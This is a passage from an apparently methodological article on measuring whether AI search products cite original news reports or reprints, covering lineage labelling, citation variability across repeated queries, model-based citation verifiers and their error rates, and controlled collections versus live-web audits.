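Because the samples are small, the 95 percent confidence intervals are wide, at about 56 to 76 percent for the original citation rate and 47 to 76 percent for the false corroboration rate. Both would be wider if many of the claims concerned the same few stories, since one blocked page could then affect several results.

### What could distort the results

Lineage is hard to establish for real articles. Metales and colleagues had two people label 250 pairs of articles that software had selected as likely reports of the same event. The two disagreed on 25 pairs and agreed that another 22 were unclear, leaving 19 percent of the pairs unsettled.

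Publication dates do not reliably identify where information originated. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026) compares rules for dividing payments among publishers whose work AI answers cite, including one that rewards the earliest publication. One publisher's share rose from 0.62 percent under the Equal rule to 4.70 percent under the date-based rule. But the paper acknowledges that the date-based rule rewards "priority, not originality", and the rule considers only pages that the system cited. If the system cites the Gazette and a later reprint, such a rule would credit the Gazette and overlook the agency.

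Undetected rewrites would make a system look better than it is. Evaluators who mistake a rewrite for an original report count a link to it as a link to an original. They also count the rewrite and its source as two independent reports, which lowers the measured false corroboration rate. A collection made for the test avoids this problem because its designers know which articles are rewrites.

Benchmark designers can miss accidental copies of a fact. Yuan and colleagues examined a benchmark that lists the pages that contain each answer. For one in five questions, they found a copy of a necessary fact on another page, and an independent review suggested that the true share was 30 to 33 percent. Designers should therefore search the whole collection for each fact before they edit it. They should also list every page that supports a claim separately from the page where it originated, so that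 a citation to a reprint counts as supported but not as reaching the original.

A paywall or a blocked crawler can prevent a system from citing the original, as Suzgun and colleagues suspected had happened with the BBC. A controlled test can run each story twice, with and without the agency's page available. When the page is unavailable, an answer that names the agency and links to a reprint should count as correct. Scoring only the link would penalise a system that correctly identified the story's source.

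The same question can also produce different citations each time it is asked. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) compared the websites cited in repeated runs and found a typical Jaccard similarity of 0.30 for Gemini, 0.40 for SearchGPT and 0.50 for Perplexity. At 0.30, two answers that each cite ten websites share only four or five. *Ask Again* (2026) found that 64 percent of pairs of ChatGPT answers that used an identical search query cited different sets of websites, so differences in the query do not explain all of the variation.

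*The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on Reddit, recommends repeating each query and reporting how much the sources overlap. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) mentions a suggestion to run each query seven or eight times but warns that it comes from a small set of Swiss queries. Eight runs would be too few to measure one story accurately. If a system cites the original half the time, the margin of error is about 35 percentage points. Repeating queries also cannot replace testing more stories, because each story has its own pattern of copies and blocked pages.

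Citations also change over longer periods. The same survey describes an audit in which Google's AI Overviews kept 18 percent of their cited pages over two months, compared with 45 percent for ordinary search results. A difference measured before and after a correction could partly reflect this turnover. Researchers could estimate how much by asking about uncorrected stories on the same dates.

Evaluators often cannot read the cited pages. Seo and colleagues retrieved 58.3 percent of the URLs in CiteTrace, and after further exclusions they could judge 60 percent of all citations. Their distortion rate of 30.6 percent applies only to the citations they judged. If none of the remaining citations distorted their source, the overall rate would be 18 percent, and if all of them did, it would be 58 percent. Many of the missing pages were from forums, which often blocked the crawler. Seo and colleagues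 argue that leaving out these pages makes their failure rates too low. This argument is more convincing for their measure of unsuitable sources than for distortion.

### When the judge is a model

Large evaluations usually use software to judge whether a page supports a claim, and the choice of software can change the measured error rate severalfold. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared five verifiers on identical answers. The share of citations flagged as unsupported ranged from about 3 to about 18 percent, and the verifiers often flagged different citations.

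Testing the verifiers on claims with human labels reveals the kinds of mistakes they make. On 208 such claims, the most lenient verifier accepted 90 percent of the supported claims but caught only 54 percent of the unsupported ones. The strictest caught 97 percent of the unsupported claims but accepted only 25 percent of the supported ones. With those error rates, the lenient verifier would report a support score of about 86 percent in the invented case, and the strict one about 23 percent:

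- Lenient: 0.90 × 90 + 0.46 × 10 ≈ 86
- Strict: 0.25 × 90 + 0.03 × 10 ≈ 23

Researchers can't simply use these error rates to correct other results. A verifier that rejects three quarters of supported claims would have flagged most of the citations in the systems' answers, but none of the five verifiers flagged more than about 18 percent, so the strict verifier must have behaved very differently on the two sets of texts. The human labels used to measure a verifier's errors should come from the same kind of material as the evaluation.

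Goo and colleagues also use human labels to limit how many unsupported citations go unnoticed. Suppose people have identified 99 unsupported citations and the verifier has given each a support score. To catch at least 90 percent of new unsupported citations, the evaluators flag every citation that scores at or below the 90th-lowest of those 99 scores. The guarantee holds only if the new unsupported citations resemble the labelled ones, and it does not limit false alarms.

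Agreement among models is a weaker standard. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight model judges on 624 claims and found no statistically clear difference between them in judging support. But the answers treated as correct came from a panel of six models, so the judges could all have shared the panel's mistakes. The panel's members disagreed on 378 decisions about relevance or support and on none about whether a link worked. In a controlled collection with recorded lineage, checking provenance can be about as certain as checking links, because a program can look up whether a cited address belongs to the original.

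Models may also detect that a passage has been edited, as Qwen2.5-14B often did in the experiments by Abbas and colleagues. Qwen2.5-7B disputed the source only once and Llama-3.1-8B five times, but newer models may do so more often. Answers that dispute the source need a separate category because they draw on both the page and the model's memory. Small, plausible edits would reduce the problem, and reporting the rate of such answers would show how much of it remains.

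### Controlled collections and live-web audits

A controlled collection can show what causes an error. If its designers add five reprints and change nothing else, and a system becomes more likely to write that several sources agree, the reprints caused the difference. The designers also know which document is the original, how the copies descend from it, and when each correction appeared. But they choose how many copies to include and usually supply the search engine too, so the results do not show how often people encounter these errors in a commercial product.

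An audit of the live web can measure that frequency, because it tests the product with its own index, ranking and licensing deals. It is much less able to identify causes, because the auditor cannot edit the Gazette's page, may not know whether the system could open the agency's page, and has to estimate lineage from texts, credits and dates. Publishing false articles as a test would give the auditor more control, but other AI systems could then repeat the errors, as they did with bixonimania.

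The two methods can be combined without publishing anything. Auditors could save the pages a product cites, search for their originals, and give both sets to a language model in a closed test. If a product cites the Gazette but the model behind it cites the agency whenever it receives both pages, the likely cause of the wrong citation is the product's search or its access to the agency's site. If the model still cites the Gazette, giving the product access to the agency's page would probably not be enough to correct the citation.
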